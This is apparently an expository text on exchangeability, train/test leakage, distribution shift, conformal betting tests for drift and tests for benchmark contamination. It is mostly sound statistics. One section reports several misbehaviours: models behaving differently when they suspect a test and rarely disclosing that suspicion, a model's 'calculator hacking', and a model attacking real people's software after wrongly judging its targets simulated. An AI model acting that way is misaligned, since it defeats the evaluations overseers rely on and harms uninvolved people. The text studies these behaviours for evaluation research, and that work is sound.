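Real data often break both assumptions because records come in groups, populations change, and a model in use can alter the data it later receives. A random split into training and test sets hides these problems because it makes the test records exchangeable with the training records, but not with the records the model will receive in use. A model trained on EEG-like brain recordings can therefore be 97% accurate on a random test set but only 71% accurate on new people.

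### Which assumption fails

Under exchangeability, all observations have the same distribution and all pairs have the same joint distribution. These two conditions are enough to sort most real cases:

| Case | Independent | Same distribution | Exchangeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scans from one machine of unknown type | No | Yes | Yes |
| Households drawn from a list without replacement | No | Yes | Yes |
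| Several scans per patient, listed patient by patient | No | Yes | No |
| Prices that rise steadily, with independent errors | Yes | No | No |
| Training data from one hospital, use at another | Possibly | No | No |
| Loans, when a model decides who gets one | No | No | No |

In the first two rows only independence fails, so the marginal coverage of conformal prediction still holds. In the third row exchangeability also fails, because two scans of one patient resemble each other more than scans of two different patients do, so not all pairs have the same joint distribution. The rising prices show that independence does not guarantee exchangeability. The latest price tends to be the highest, whereas under exchangeability every position is equally likely to hold the highest value.

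### What a random split does

Suppose the error of a model that predicts house prices grows by $1,000 a month, from $1,000 in the first month to $20,000 in the twentieth. We shuffle the 20 errors, calibrate on 19 of them and test on the remaining one, using the 18th smallest calibration error as the threshold. Coverage over all shuffles is exactly 90%, as with the shuffled numbers 1 to 20.

In month 21 the error is $21,000. The threshold is at most $19,000 however the months are shuffled, so the interval misses the true price. The 90% figure was correct for a month picked at random from the 20 that were shuffled, but month 21 was not one of them. Even a thousand shuffles would not reveal this problem, but calibrating on the first 19 months and testing on the 20th would.

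### Several records per patient

Suppose a hospital has ten brain scans of each of 100 patients, 50 of whom have a disease. The scans show each patient's anatomy clearly but contain no sign of the disease. A model labels a new scan by finding the most similar training scan and copying its label.

We first split by record, holding out 200 of the 1,000 scans at random. Each test scan's patient has nine other scans, and the chance that all nine are also in the test set is less than one in two million. The most similar training scan is therefore almost certainly from the same patient, and the model's accuracy is nearly 100%. If we instead split by patient, holding out all the scans of 20 patients, the most similar training scan belongs to someone else, and accuracy falls to about 50%, which is no better than guessing.

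Both figures are correct. The model would be right about further scans of the same 100 patients, as long as their health did not change, but it is useless for new patients. A hospital that wants to diagnose new patients needs to split the data by patient.

*Model validation in machine learning* (2026) gives an EEG-like example with 30 people and 20 recordings per person. When the data were split by recording, the model made 18 errors in 600 (97.0% accuracy). Holding out one whole person at a time raised this to 174 errors (71.0% accuracy), so splitting by recording had missed about nine in ten errors. Accuracy for individual people ranged from 50% to 95%, so estimating accuracy for new people depends mainly on having enough people rather than enough recordings.

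The same is true of calibration. Suppose we calibrate on 100 scans from each of ten patients, and all scans of a patient have the same score. For 99% coverage, the threshold is the 991st smallest of the 1,000 scores, which belongs to the patient with the highest scores. A new patient is equally likely to have any rank among the 11 patients, so the actual coverage is $10/11$, or 90.9%. More scans of the same ten patients would not raise it. If we used one score per patient, the method would return every possible answer, because ten scores are too few for a 99% guarantee.

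Public medical data sets often contain several images of the same patient. One collection of 3,064 brain-tumour images comes from 233 patients, an average of 13 images each. *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* (2026) traces 201 test images in a later benchmark back to this collection. For 192 of them (95.5%), the benchmark's training set contains another image of the same patient.

*Eye-Specific Supervision and Fellow-Eye Leakage Audit for Multi-Disease Binocular Fundus Recognition* (2026) collects earlier measurements of the effect. Yağış and colleagues found that splitting slices of brain scans at random inflated accuracy for Alzheimer's and Parkinson's disease by 29% to 55% across four data sets. In digital pathology, putting image tiles from the same person in both the training and test sets inflated scores by up to 41%.

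Such comparisons need care because changing the split also changes the images the model trains on. *Duplicate- and Patient-Overlap Leakage in Brain MRI Tumor Classification* (2026) compares splits by patient and by image with the same number of images and the same class counts in each fold, but still cautions that the difference is not purely an effect of patient identity. The study of eyes goes further by scoring both models on the same test images, some from patients whose other eye was in the training data and some from unseen patients.

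Linked nodes in a network tend to resemble each other, but they may not form groups with clear boundaries, because each node has its own neighbours. If we hide the labels of randomly chosen nodes in a fixed network, the hidden and visible nodes are exchangeable, as in Tang and Liu's example. This no longer holds for nodes that join the network later. In *Distribution Free Prediction Sets for Node Classification*, Clarkson (2023) calibrates on the new node's neighbours, because choosing calibration nodes at random ignores the links.

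### Splits by time

Measurements taken close together in time also resemble each other. *Time-Aware Validation of Machine Learning Fuel Consumption Models* (2026) uses data that a Canadian coast guard ship recorded every second. Under a random split, nearly every test second has neighbouring seconds in the training set. With this split, two methods based on decision trees explained 98% and 99% of the variance in fuel use, compared with 71% to 80% for four linear models. Each model's training and test scores were close, which people often take as a sign that a model generalises. But when the models trained on earlier data and predicted later data, the linear models did better than the tree-based ones.

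Methods also rank differently under time-based splits than under random splits in TabReD, a 2024 benchmark built from industrial tables.

The gap can also be small. *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?* (2026) uses AUC to compare the two splits for models that predict ad clicks. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random click above a random non-click, and guessing gives 0.5.

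| Model | Random split | Test on the nearest later day |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.7455 | 0.7320 |
| DeepFM (neural network) | 0.7570 | 0.7431 |
| DCN-v2 (neural network) | 0.7549 | 0.7408 |

The random split added about 0.014 in each case. With a different training window, the three models scored 0.7457, 0.7562 and 0.7558 on the nearest day, about as high as under the random split. Two and three days later, scores under the random split were higher by 0.009 to 0.019. The gap thus depends on how much the data changed between the chosen days.

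Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, found the same dependence across 129 tables with a time column. In 14 of them the timestamps were genuine, and random cross-validation inflated the AUC by 0.023 on average. In the other 115, which were exchange-rate data or had a time column with no real meaning, the average effect was close to zero. When the data don't drift, splitting by time changes the estimate little, so it is a low-risk precaution.

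A time-based split does not separate groups, though. *Auditing Identity and Timing Signals in Operational Logs* (2026) uses the latest fifth of the records in several data sets as the test set. This leaves 95% of disk drives and 75% of mortgages with records on both sides of the cut. Having earlier records of the same drive or mortgage in the training set still helped after the time split, by 0.043 and 0.064 in two comparisons for mortgages and by about 0.04 for drives. For ships, the effect was too small to distinguish from zero.

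*The frame-level leakage trap* (2026) compares all three kinds of split on the task of separating the surface colours in an image from the lighting. Image quality was 17.65 decibels when frames were split at random, 17.28 when the test frames came later in the same scenes, and 16.16 when the test scenes were new. The time split thus removed only a quarter of the random split's inflation over new scenes, because characters, materials and lights stay the same throughout a scene.

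### Leakage in published research

Overlapping patients are one form of *data leakage*, in which a model gains information in training that it would not have about new cases. Roth cites a survey by Kapoor and Narayanan, who in 2023 counted 294 papers affected by leakage in 17 scientific fields. By mid-2024 their count had risen to 648 papers in 30 fields. The count includes only papers in which someone found the error, so it does not measure how common leakage is.

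Roth added one leakage error at a time to a correct analysis of 2,047 tables and measured the change in AUC. Computing averages for rescaling from the full data set, including test records, changed the AUC by at most 0.005, although textbooks often warn against it. Choosing the model with the best test score inflated the AUC by 0.040 on average, for the same reason that choosing a model on the calibration set lowers conformal coverage. Copies of test records in the training set had the largest effects, raising the AUC by over 0.07 in extreme cases, and decision trees gained the most because they can memorise individual records.

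These experiments all used random folds, so any groups hidden in the tables would have inflated the results of both the correct and the faulty analyses. The small effects they found are therefore weak evidence about data with several records per patient.

### Changed populations

Sometimes a model is used on data from a different source than its training data. WILDS, a 2021 collection of data sets, includes tissue slides from five hospitals. A standard tumour detector was right about 93% of the time on held-out patches from its training slides, but only about 70% of the time on slides from a hospital outside its training data. Part of that gap may come from the slides being new, not the hospital. Wild-Time, a similar collection from 2022, covers changes over time and showed an average performance drop of about 20% on later data.

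Even carefully repeating the original data collection may not produce data from the same distribution. In 2019 Recht and colleagues built a new test set for the image benchmark ImageNet by following the original procedure, and the accuracy of existing models fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. Roth attributes the drop to years of reusing the old test set, but Recht and colleagues thought it more likely that the new images were slightly harder to classify.

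Thresholds are especially sensitive to such changes because they depend on the highest calibration scores. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) tests detectors for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a language model's safeguards. One detector had its threshold set to give false alarms on 5% of harmless prompts from a curated collection. With prompts from real users, its false alarm rate was 11.6% to 27.2%, depending on the language model. The curated prompts had lower scores, so the threshold was too low for prompts from real users. Calibrating on real users' prompts brought the rate closer to 5%, but a threshold from one set of real users did not transfer exactly to another.

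### Selection and feedback

Selection can break exchangeability even if the population never changes. Suppose half of all clinical trials last one year and half last six years, and we collect those that had finished by the end of 2025. Among trials that started in 2023, only the short ones are in our data. If we split by start date, the test set contains the latest trials, nearly all of which are short.

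*Early Risk Stratification of Dosing Errors in Clinical Trials Using Machine Learning* (2026) reports this problem. Short trials also tend to enrol fewer patients, so the test set would have contained too many small trials. Sorting the trials by completion date instead reduced the difference between training and test sets.

A model's decisions can also determine which data are collected. A lender that uses a model to reject applicants never learns whether they would have repaid, so its next training set contains only people approved under the old model. Applicants may also change their behaviour once they know what improves their chance of approval, which researchers call *performative prediction*.

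Conversations with a language model have the same feedback, because what a user writes depends on the model's earlier replies. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tried to predict how often OpenAI's GPT-5.4 would misbehave. They took real conversations between users and the earlier GPT-5.2, cut each one off after a user's message and let GPT-5.4 write the next reply. To measure the effect of using another model's conversations, they later repeated this with GPT-5.4's own. Across 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the two sets of estimated rates differed by a factor of about 2.5 at most. Some of that difference may reflect changes in what users asked for between the two releases, rather than feedback.

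### Questions that share a passage

Benchmarks for language models often ask several questions about one passage. A model that misunderstands the passage is likely to get several of them wrong, so its results on those questions are correlated, as are results on several scans of one patient. A standard error that treats all questions as independent is then too small.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, corrects it by adding the covariance between questions in the same group, or cluster. Let $s_{i,c}$ be the score on question $i$ of cluster $c$, $\bar s$ the average score and $n$ the number of questions. Then

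$$SE_{\text{clustered}}^2=SE_{\text{naive}}^2+\frac1{n^2}\sum_c\sum_i\sum_{j\ne i}(s_{i,c}-\bar s)(s_{j,c}-\bar s).$$

If every cluster has $m$ questions and the scores on any two questions in the same cluster have correlation $\rho$, the standard error is about $\sqrt{1+(m-1)\rho}$ times what it would be if the scores were independent. This factor is 1 when $\rho=0$ and rises to $\sqrt m$ when $\rho=1$, because each cluster then counts as a single question.

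Miller computed both versions for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. DROP and RACE-H test reading comprehension, and MGSM has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages. The last column below shows how many independent questions would be equally informative, calculated as the number of questions divided by the square of the growth factor.

| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Naive error | Clustered error | Growth | Worth about |
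|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 times | 1,000 questions |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 times | 700 questions |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 times | 2,900 questions |

DROP has about 16 questions per passage and RACE-H only three or four, which explains part of the difference. The correlation within a passage also differs, at about 0.54 for DROP and 0.09 for RACE-H if we assume each dataset's questions are split evenly among its passages.

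A claim about new passages needs the clustered standard error. Serfling's inequality is enough for estimating the full benchmark score from a random subset of its questions, as it was for MMLU. Clustered standard errors need many clusters because they rely on the central limit theorem (CLT). *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns that CLT-based intervals can fail on benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred questions.

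### Models that suspect a test

Language models often output a suspicion that they are being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) cites Anthropic's figures for its model Claude Sonnet 4.5, which did so in 20% of cases early in its training and in 80% by the end.

A high rate of suspicion does not by itself show that the test inputs differ from real ones. A model can base its suspicion only on its input. If test inputs and real inputs had the same distribution, the model would suspect a test equally often in both, and it would also behave the same way in both. A model that suspected a test everywhere could therefore still give representative results. The informative quantity is the difference between the two rates. If $s_{\text{test}}$ and $s_{\text{use}}$ are the probabilities of suspicion in testing and in use, the total variation distance between the two input distributions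 is at least

$$|s_{\text{test}}-s_{\text{use}}|.$$

If the rate were 80% in tests and 10% in real use, the distance would be at least 0.7. If the rate were 80% in both, the formula would give a lower bound of zero, so the inputs could be identical or very different.

Models can often suspect that real use is a test. Li and colleagues showed six models transcripts of real work sessions and asked whether they came from a test. The models answered yes about half the time. Which model had written the transcript explained 11.25% of the variance in their answers, mainly through its writing style. All six found transcripts by Claude Opus 4.5 the most realistic.

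A model's mistaken suspicion that its situation is simulated can have serious consequences. In July 2026, during a security test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack the software of real people who had nothing to do with the test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the situation in simulation. The model frequently reasoned that its targets were simulated, and justified this with invalid arguments.

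Comparing test transcripts with real ones is more informative. In a larger experiment by Li and colleagues, 12 models had to tell the two apart, and their AUCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. If both kinds of transcript had the same distribution, the AUCs would be close to 0.5, so these tests differed from this sample of real use. Some of the difference may come from the choice of tasks, since the tests contained many short questions and the real transcripts contained more coding sessions.

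If a model doesn't mention being tested, that is only weak evidence that the test is realistic. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, cites AISI results in which Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests correctly 80% of the time but disclosed any awareness of being tested in only 2.3% of interactions. Reviewing a model's actions and written reasoning may not show whether it recognized the test either. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), pre-release tests indicate that several properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening.

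Tests can also differ from real use even when models suspect a test equally often in both. When Williams and colleagues replayed real conversations, models suspected a test about as often as in real use. Yet one form of cheating by GPT-5.4, which the researchers call calculator hacking, was 21 times as frequent in real use as predicted, at 35.2 cases per 100,000 replies instead of 1.7. The main cause seems to have been that the simulation did not accurately reproduce the real computing environment.

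Whether suspicion of a test changes behaviour depends on the model and on the test's apparent purpose. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment, which its author calls tentative, in which models were told that their environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 then took a forbidden shortcut in 7% of attempts instead of 34%, while the rate for the older Fable 5.1 barely changed, from 57% to 53%. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found no significant change when they told agents only that they were in a test. Naming the test's objective greatly improved behaviour if the stated objective was correct and greatly worsened it if it was not. All six models they studied did worse in safety tests than in comparable real situations, so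 a recognisable test can also make a model look less safe than it is.

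## Can data reveal that an assumption is false?

Data can show that a sequence is not exchangeable if the violation lasts long enough. However, no amount of data from a single infinite sequence can show that the sequence is exchangeable but not IID.

### Exchangeable or IID?

For infinite sequences, every valid test of IID is also a valid test of exchangeability at the same level. A 5% test of IID therefore rejects an infinitely exchangeable sequence at most 5% of the time, even if the sequence is far from IID. *Testing exchangeability* (Ramdas, Ruf and colleagues, 2021) calls testing IID against exchangeability "futile". A data set of fixed size can sometimes provide evidence against IID but not against exchangeability, as when exactly 500 of 1,000 tosses land heads.

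Several independent sequences can also reveal the difference between IID data and data that are only exchangeable. Suppose that for each sequence, someone picks one of two coins with equal probability and tosses it many times. One coin lands heads with probability 0.3 and the other with probability 0.7. Each sequence looks IID, with about 30% or 70% heads. Over ten long sequences, the chance that all used the same coin is only 1 in 512, so we will almost certainly see both percentages. If all the tosses were IID, every long sequence would have about the same share of heads.

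Short sequences also help if there are enough of them. Two tosses from the same sequence match with probability $0.7^2+0.3^2=0.58$, and two tosses from different sequences match with probability 0.5. Under IID these probabilities would be equal. If we lay the sequences end to end, the combined sequence is not exchangeable, because tosses of one coin resemble each other, as scans of one patient do. We can therefore check whether the data are IID by testing whether the combined sequence is exchangeable.

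### Betting against exchangeability

Some violations of exchangeability are almost impossible to detect from data. If a coin's first toss lands heads with probability 0.1 and every later toss with probability 0.2, the sequence is not exchangeable, but a single toss is too little evidence to show that the first probability was different.

A permutation test works for lasting violations once the data set is complete. But someone monitoring a model in use wants to test again after every observation, and repeated tests accumulate false alarms. In 2003, Vovk, Nouretdinov and Gammerman introduced a betting method that solves this problem. It turns each new observation into a conformal p-value and bets that these p-values are not uniform.

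When observation $n$ arrives, we compute scores for all the observations so far, ignoring their order. Let $a_n$ be the number of scores higher than the newest one, and let $b_n$ be the number equal to it, counting the newest score itself. The p-value is

$$p_n=\frac{a_n+\theta_n b_n}{n},$$

with a fresh random number $\theta_n$ between 0 and 1 at each step to break ties. A low p-value means that the new observation is stranger than most of the earlier ones.

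If the data are exchangeable, the p-values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. This is easiest to see when the scores are all different and never change. The $n$th score then has one of $n$ possible ranks among the first $n$ scores. There are $1\times2\times\dots\times n=n!$ possible lists of ranks, and each list corresponds to exactly one ordering. All orderings are equally likely, so all lists are too, which makes the ranks independent and uniform. The random number spreads each rank evenly over an interval of length $1/n$.

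Even if the scores change as data arrive, the p-values are independent and uniform, which we can show by working backwards. Given the first $n$ observations but not their order, each is equally likely to have come last, so $p_n$ is uniform. Once we know which came last, the other $n-1$ are still in random order, so $p_{n-1}$ is uniform whatever $p_n$ was. The same argument applies to each earlier p-value, back to the first.

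Now a bettor starts with £1. Before each p-value, the bettor chooses a *betting function* $f_n\ge0$ whose average over the interval from 0 to 1 is 1. The choice may depend on earlier p-values. The p-value then multiplies the capital by $f_n(p_n)$, so after $n$ steps the capital is

$$S_n=f_1(p_1)\,f_2(p_2)\cdots f_n(p_n).$$

The sequence $S_0=1,S_1,S_2,\dots$ is a *conformal test martingale*. A martingale is a process whose expected next value, given its past, equals its current value. This holds here because, under exchangeability, the next p-value is uniform whatever came before, so

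$$E[S_n\mid p_1,\dots,p_{n-1}]=S_{n-1}\int_0^1 f_n(p)\,dp=S_{n-1}.$$

### The bound on false alarms

Suppose we raise an alarm when the capital first reaches $c$. Ville's inequality, from 1939, says that for exchangeable data

$$P(S_n\ge c\ \text{for some } n)\ \le\ \frac1c .$$

To prove it, suppose the bettor stops betting as soon as the capital reaches $c$. Stopping doesn't make a fair game unfair, so the expected capital after $N$ steps is still £1. If there has been an alarm by then, the bettor holds at least $c$, and the probability of that is at most $1/c$, as for any e-value. This bound holds for every $N$, so it also holds if the monitoring never ends.

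With $c=100$, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1%. By contrast, raising an alarm whenever a p-value falls below 1% gives a 63% chance of a false alarm within 100 observations.

### A run with rising errors

In the earlier house-price example, the model's error starts at $1,000 and grows by $1,000 a month. We use the error as the score. Each new error is the largest so far, so the p-value in month $n$ is $\theta_n/n$. For simplicity, we set every random number $\theta_n$ to 0.5. The bettor uses $f(p)=\frac{1}{2\sqrt p}$ every month, which pays more than £1 per pound staked if the p-value is below 0.25. The last column shows the same bets with the errors shuffled into the order 7, 3, 12, 9, 1, 15, 5, 10, 2, 8, 11 (in thousands of dollars).

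| Month | p-value | Payout per £1 | Capital | Capital after the shuffle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.71 | £0.71 | £0.71 |
| 3 | 0.167 | 1.22 | £0.87 | £0.50 |
| 5 | 0.100 | 1.58 | £1.94 | £0.22 |
| 7 | 0.071 | 1.87 | £6.27 | £0.23 |
| 9 | 0.056 | 2.12 | £26.62 | £0.11 |
| 11 | 0.045 | 2.35 | £139.61 | £0.09 |

The capital passes £100 in month 11, although no single p-value is below 4%. With the least favourable random numbers, the capital would still pass £100 in month 17.

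The last column shows that betting usually loses money when there is no violation of the assumption to detect. The expected capital stays at £1, but only because of rare large wins. The expected logarithm of one payout is $\frac12-\ln2\approx-0.19$, so in a typical run the capital shrinks by about 18% per observation.

### The postal digits

The best-known test of this kind uses 9,298 handwritten digits from US Postal Service (USPS) zip codes, in their original order. It scores how strange each image is by comparing its distance to the nearest image of the same digit with its distance to the nearest image of a different digit. An image is strange if it looks more like another digit than like its own.

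*Plug-in martingales for testing exchangeability on-line* (Fedorova et al., 2012) compares two ways of betting on these p-values. The *simple mixture* averages the capital from all bets of the form $f(p)=\kappa p^{\kappa-1}$ with $\kappa$ between 0 and 1; the house-price bettor used $\kappa=\frac12$. The *plug-in* method estimates the distribution of past p-values and bets that the next one will follow it, so it can also profit when the p-values are too high or cluster in the middle. *Testing randomness* (Vovk, 2019) reports a third method, which moves money between several bets on low p-values and sometimes places no bet.

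| Method | Final capital, original order | Final capital, shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Plug-in | $3.9\times10^{8}$ | About 0.01 |
| Simple mixture | $2.0\times10^{10}$ | About 0.01 |
| Moving between bets | $4.71\times10^{18}$ | 0.0142 |

The last column is a control, because shuffling guarantees exchangeability. By Ville's inequality, the probability that exchangeable data would ever produce a capital of $4.71\times10^{18}$ is at most about $2\times10^{-19}$. Vovk acknowledges that he chose the method's two settings partly because they worked well on these digits, so the bound isn't strictly valid, but it is so small that the evidence against exchangeability remains strong even after allowing for this. He judges that a classifier trained on the early digits would definitely have needed retraining after about the 2,400th digit.

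We can't tell from a large capital what changed, so Vovk (2020), in *Testing for concept shift online*, separates two causes. In a *label shift*, the frequencies of the labels change, as when flu becomes more common. In a *concept shift*, the same label starts to look different, as when a new strain of flu causes new symptoms. He tests for concept shift by comparing each new image only with earlier images of the same digit, and for label shift by giving all images of a digit the same score. Under exchangeability, the two streams of p-values are independent of each other, so the product of the two capitals is also the capital of a bettor in a fair game.

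With the original score, the bet on label shift alone ended above the combined test's $4.71\times10^{18}$. The bet on concept shift reached about $10^{10}$ and climbed steadily only in the last 2,007 images, which came from a separate test set. Vovk raised the product to $5.16\times10^{43}$ by pairing the original score for label shift with a different one for concept shift, a pairing he chose after seeing how each bet performed.

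### Monitoring a deployed model

*Retrain or not retrain* (2021) examines how an alarm can tell a model's owner when to consider retraining it. Shrinking capital is a serious problem for this use. After 1,000 exchangeable observations, the house-price bettor would typically have about £$10^{-84}$ left and would need a very long time to recover after a change in the data.

One remedy, the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, adds £1 to the bets before every observation and raises an alarm when the total reaches $c$. Under exchangeability the bets are fair, so the expected total equals the expected number of pounds added, even at the time of the first alarm. The total is then at least $c$, so the expected wait for the first false alarm is at least $c$ observations. This guarantee is weaker than Ville's, because a false alarm may become certain in the long run. But the procedure reacts faster to a change,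 because money added just before the change has not had time to shrink.

*Betting on Moments* (Hallberg Szabadváry, 2026) studies the Simple Jumper, a method that needs little computation. It divides the capital among five accounts, with settings $\varepsilon$ of $-1$, $-\frac12$, 0, $\frac12$ and 1. At each step, the method multiplies the money in each account by $1+\varepsilon(p-\frac12)$, where $p$ is the current p-value. Accounts with negative settings gain from low p-values, and those with positive settings gain from high ones. Before each step, the method takes a small share of every account, such as 1%, and divides it equally among the five, so some money is always available to bet on a new kind of change.

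The Simple Jumper misses changes that leave the average p-value at $\frac12$. For example, if new observations become either very ordinary or very strange, so that p-values crowd near 0 and 1 in equal numbers, the expected payout of every account is exactly 1. Hallberg Szabadváry replaces $p-\frac12$ with polynomials that respond to other features of the distribution, such as its spread. One new payout, $1+\frac12(6p^2-6p+1)$, is high when $p$ is near 0 or 1 and low in between. In a simulation with p-values of this kind, whose variance is 0.156 instead of the uniform distribution's 0.083, this payout has an expected value of 1.22 per observation. The Simple Jumper lost money in the simulation, while the new version's capital grew exponentially.

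The best share of capital to move depends on how suddenly the data change, which nobody knows in advance. Hallberg Szabadváry recommends averaging the capital over five shares from 0.01% to 100%. At 100%, the accounts are equal before every step, so their gains and losses cancel and the total capital stays constant. Since this is one of the five amounts averaged, the average never falls below a fifth of the starting capital.

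An alarm can occur even when the model has improved. If its errors suddenly shrink, the p-values rise, and a method that bets on both low and high p-values raises an alarm. Scores based on prediction errors also require the true answers, so the alarm can't come until those are known. A lender, for example, may wait years to learn whether a loan was repaid.

### Betting on the raw data

Why does the bettor look at p-values instead of the data themselves? For coin tosses, Ramdas and colleagues prove that betting on the raw data cannot work if every bet must be fair under all exchangeable distributions. Suppose the next bet multiplies the capital by $a$ for heads and $b$ for tails. To be fair for every coin, it must satisfy

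$$pa+(1-p)b=1\quad\text{for every }p\text{ between 0 and 1},$$

so $a=b=1$ and the capital never changes. If we also allow bets that favour the house, the left side may be less than 1. Then neither $a$ nor $b$ can exceed 1, and the capital never grows.

Conformal bettors avoid this problem because their bets need to be fair only given the past p-values, which do not reveal all the tosses. The decision to stop must therefore also depend only on the p-values. Someone who uses the raw data to choose when to stop loses the guarantee.

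Ramdas and colleagues removed this restriction by replacing the martingale with an *e-process*, a running e-value that remains valid whenever one stops. A bettor plays a separate game against each possible coin, using the same tosses in every game and making bets that are fair for that game's coin. The bettor may claim only the lowest capital across all the games. If the real coin has heads probability $p^*$, the claimed capital is at most the capital in the game against $p^*$. That game is fair, so Ville's inequality limits the probability of a false alarm to $1/c$, as before. The bound holds for every coin and therefore for every mixture of coins.

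Their e-process looks for *Markov* dependence, in which the probability of heads depends on the previous toss. After $t$ tosses with $h$ heads it equals

$$R_t=\frac{\text{probability of the tosses, averaged over Markov models}}{\max_p\,p^h(1-p)^{t-h}} .$$

The maximum in the denominator selects the coin with the lowest capital. For tosses that alternate between tails and heads, $R_t$ passes 20 at the tenth toss and is about 17,000 after 20 tosses. A conformal bettor who always bets on low p-values would gain nothing here. If heads count as strange, the p-values are spread over the lower half of the interval for heads and the upper half for tails, so the p-values look uniform overall. A bettor who expects alternation could switch halves at each toss and nearly double the capital each time. *Conformal testing* (2021) constructs conformal bets against Markov dependence specified in advance.

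If the data follow a Markov model and are not exchangeable, $R_t$ almost surely grows without limit, as long as the sequence cannot get stuck on one value. Ramdas and colleagues also applied $R_t$ to 4,404 days of rain records from North London, 59% of them wet, and clearly rejected exchangeability. But $R_t$ misses the pattern 00110011…, because a zero is followed equally often by a zero and a one. Detecting this pattern requires models that use the previous two tosses.

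The e-process can detect a switch from one coin to another, even though the tosses are independent. In one simulation, the probability of heads was 0.1 for 5,000 tosses and then 0.4 for another 5,000. Most heads fall in the second half, so over the whole sequence, a toss lands heads 34% of the time after heads but only 22% of the time after tails. The capital exceeded $10^{20}$ by the end. If the second coin were tossed forever, the early tosses would matter less and less, and the capital would eventually fall to zero. Ramdas and colleagues consider conformal betting particularly powerful for detecting such changes and designed their own method mainly for Markov dependence.

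### Has a language model seen the test?

A test of exchangeability can also reveal whether a language model trained on a benchmark's questions. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) uses the order in which a benchmark lists its questions. If the questions are exchangeable and the model never saw the benchmark file, the model should not systematically give the published order a higher probability than a shuffled one. A model that trained on the file may do so, because language models often memorise long passages of their training text.

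The simplest version is a permutation test whose statistic is the model's log probability for the entire file. With 100 shuffles, its p-value cannot be below $1/101$. A small p-value also requires the published order to have a higher log probability than nearly every shuffle, which is difficult if the model happens to assign higher probability to certain orders, such as those that put similar questions together.

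Oren and colleagues therefore also split the file into about 50 blocks of neighbouring questions. For each block, they take the log probability of the published order and subtract the average log probability of shuffled orders. They use a t-test to check whether the average difference across blocks is above zero. This version can give extremely small p-values, but unlike the permutation test, its guarantee holds only in the limit and its proof assumes IID questions.

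To check both versions, they trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on Wikipedia text into which they had inserted ten shuffled test sets.

| Test set | Questions | Copies in the training data | Permutation p-value | Block p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 1,000 | 1 | 0.099 | 0.156 |
| HellaSwag | 1,000 | 1 | 0.485 | 0.478 |
| OpenbookQA | 500 | 1 | 0.544 | 0.462 |
| MNLI | 1,000 | 10 | 0.01 | $2.0\times10^{-11}$ |
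| TruthfulQA | 1,000 | 10 | 0.01 | $3.4\times10^{-13}$ |
| Natural Questions | 1,000 | 10 | 0.01 | Practically zero |

The other four sets, with 50 or 100 copies, gave the same result as Natural Questions. In further experiments with one to seven copies, detection became reliable at about four. A high p-value therefore doesn't show that a model never saw the file.

Oren and colleagues then tested LLaMA2-7B, Mistral-7B, Pythia-1.4B and GPT-2 XL on eight public benchmarks and found little evidence of contamination. They consider the lowest p-value, 0.001 for Mistral on the ARC-Easy science questions, borderline given the number of tests.

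The main difficulty is that published benchmarks may not be exchangeable. If a file lists all the questions about one passage together, a good language model may assign that order a higher probability than a shuffled one, even if it has never seen the file. As a control, Oren and colleagues ran the test on models that could not have seen the benchmark. This gave suspicious results for 14 of MMLU's 57 files, which they excluded. They advise benchmark authors to shuffle their questions before publication and to say so.

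The test also detects only copies that keep the published order, so it can miss a model that trained on reworded questions or on the same questions in another order. Running it requires the model's log probabilities, which not every provider discloses.

*MEGAVERSE* (2023) later applied the test to multilingual benchmarks at the 0.001 level. It reports contamination in the instruction-tuned 7-billion-parameter versions of Gemma, Llama 2 and Mistral, on data sets including PAWS-X, XCOPA and XQUAD. XQUAD has several questions per passage, so grouping might explain part of the XQUAD result. However, grouping alone would probably have affected the Gemma base model too, and that model showed no contamination.

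## What can be guaranteed when the test data come from a different distribution?

When only the distribution of the inputs has changed, and we know how it changed, weighting the calibration data restores the full marginal coverage of conformal prediction. If we don't know what has changed, coverage falls by no more than a measure of the distance between the distributions of the calibration and test scores. We usually don't know that distance, so this guarantee requires an assumption about the size of the change.

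### A known change in the inputs

Suppose again that 80% of a hospital's patients are adults and 20% are children. Coverage is 97.5% for adults and 60% for children, which makes it 90% overall. At a second hospital, where 80% of the patients are children, coverage is $0.2\times0.975+0.8\times0.6$, or 67.5%.

This is a *covariate shift* if the inputs have a new distribution but the answer still depends on the input in the same way. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, correct for it with weights. Let $w(x)$ be the probability of input $x$ in the test data divided by its probability in the calibration data. If the hospitals differ only in their shares of children, $w$ is $0.8/0.2=4$ for a child and $0.2/0.8=0.25$ for an adult. The threshold is now the smallest calibration score $q$ for which

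$$\frac{\sum_{i:\,S_i\le q}w(X_i)}{\sum_{i=1}^{n}w(X_i)+w(X_{n+1})}\ \ge\ 1-\alpha,$$

or infinity if there is none. With equal weights, this is the ordinary conformal threshold.

Suppose the 100 calibration patients are 80 adults and 20 children. Their weights add up to 100, and a new child, with a weight of 4, brings the total to 104. For 90% coverage, patients above the threshold may have a total weight of at most 10.4, including the new child's 4. The remaining 6.4 is enough for one calibration child but not two. The unweighted method allows nine calibration patients above the threshold, and all nine could be children.

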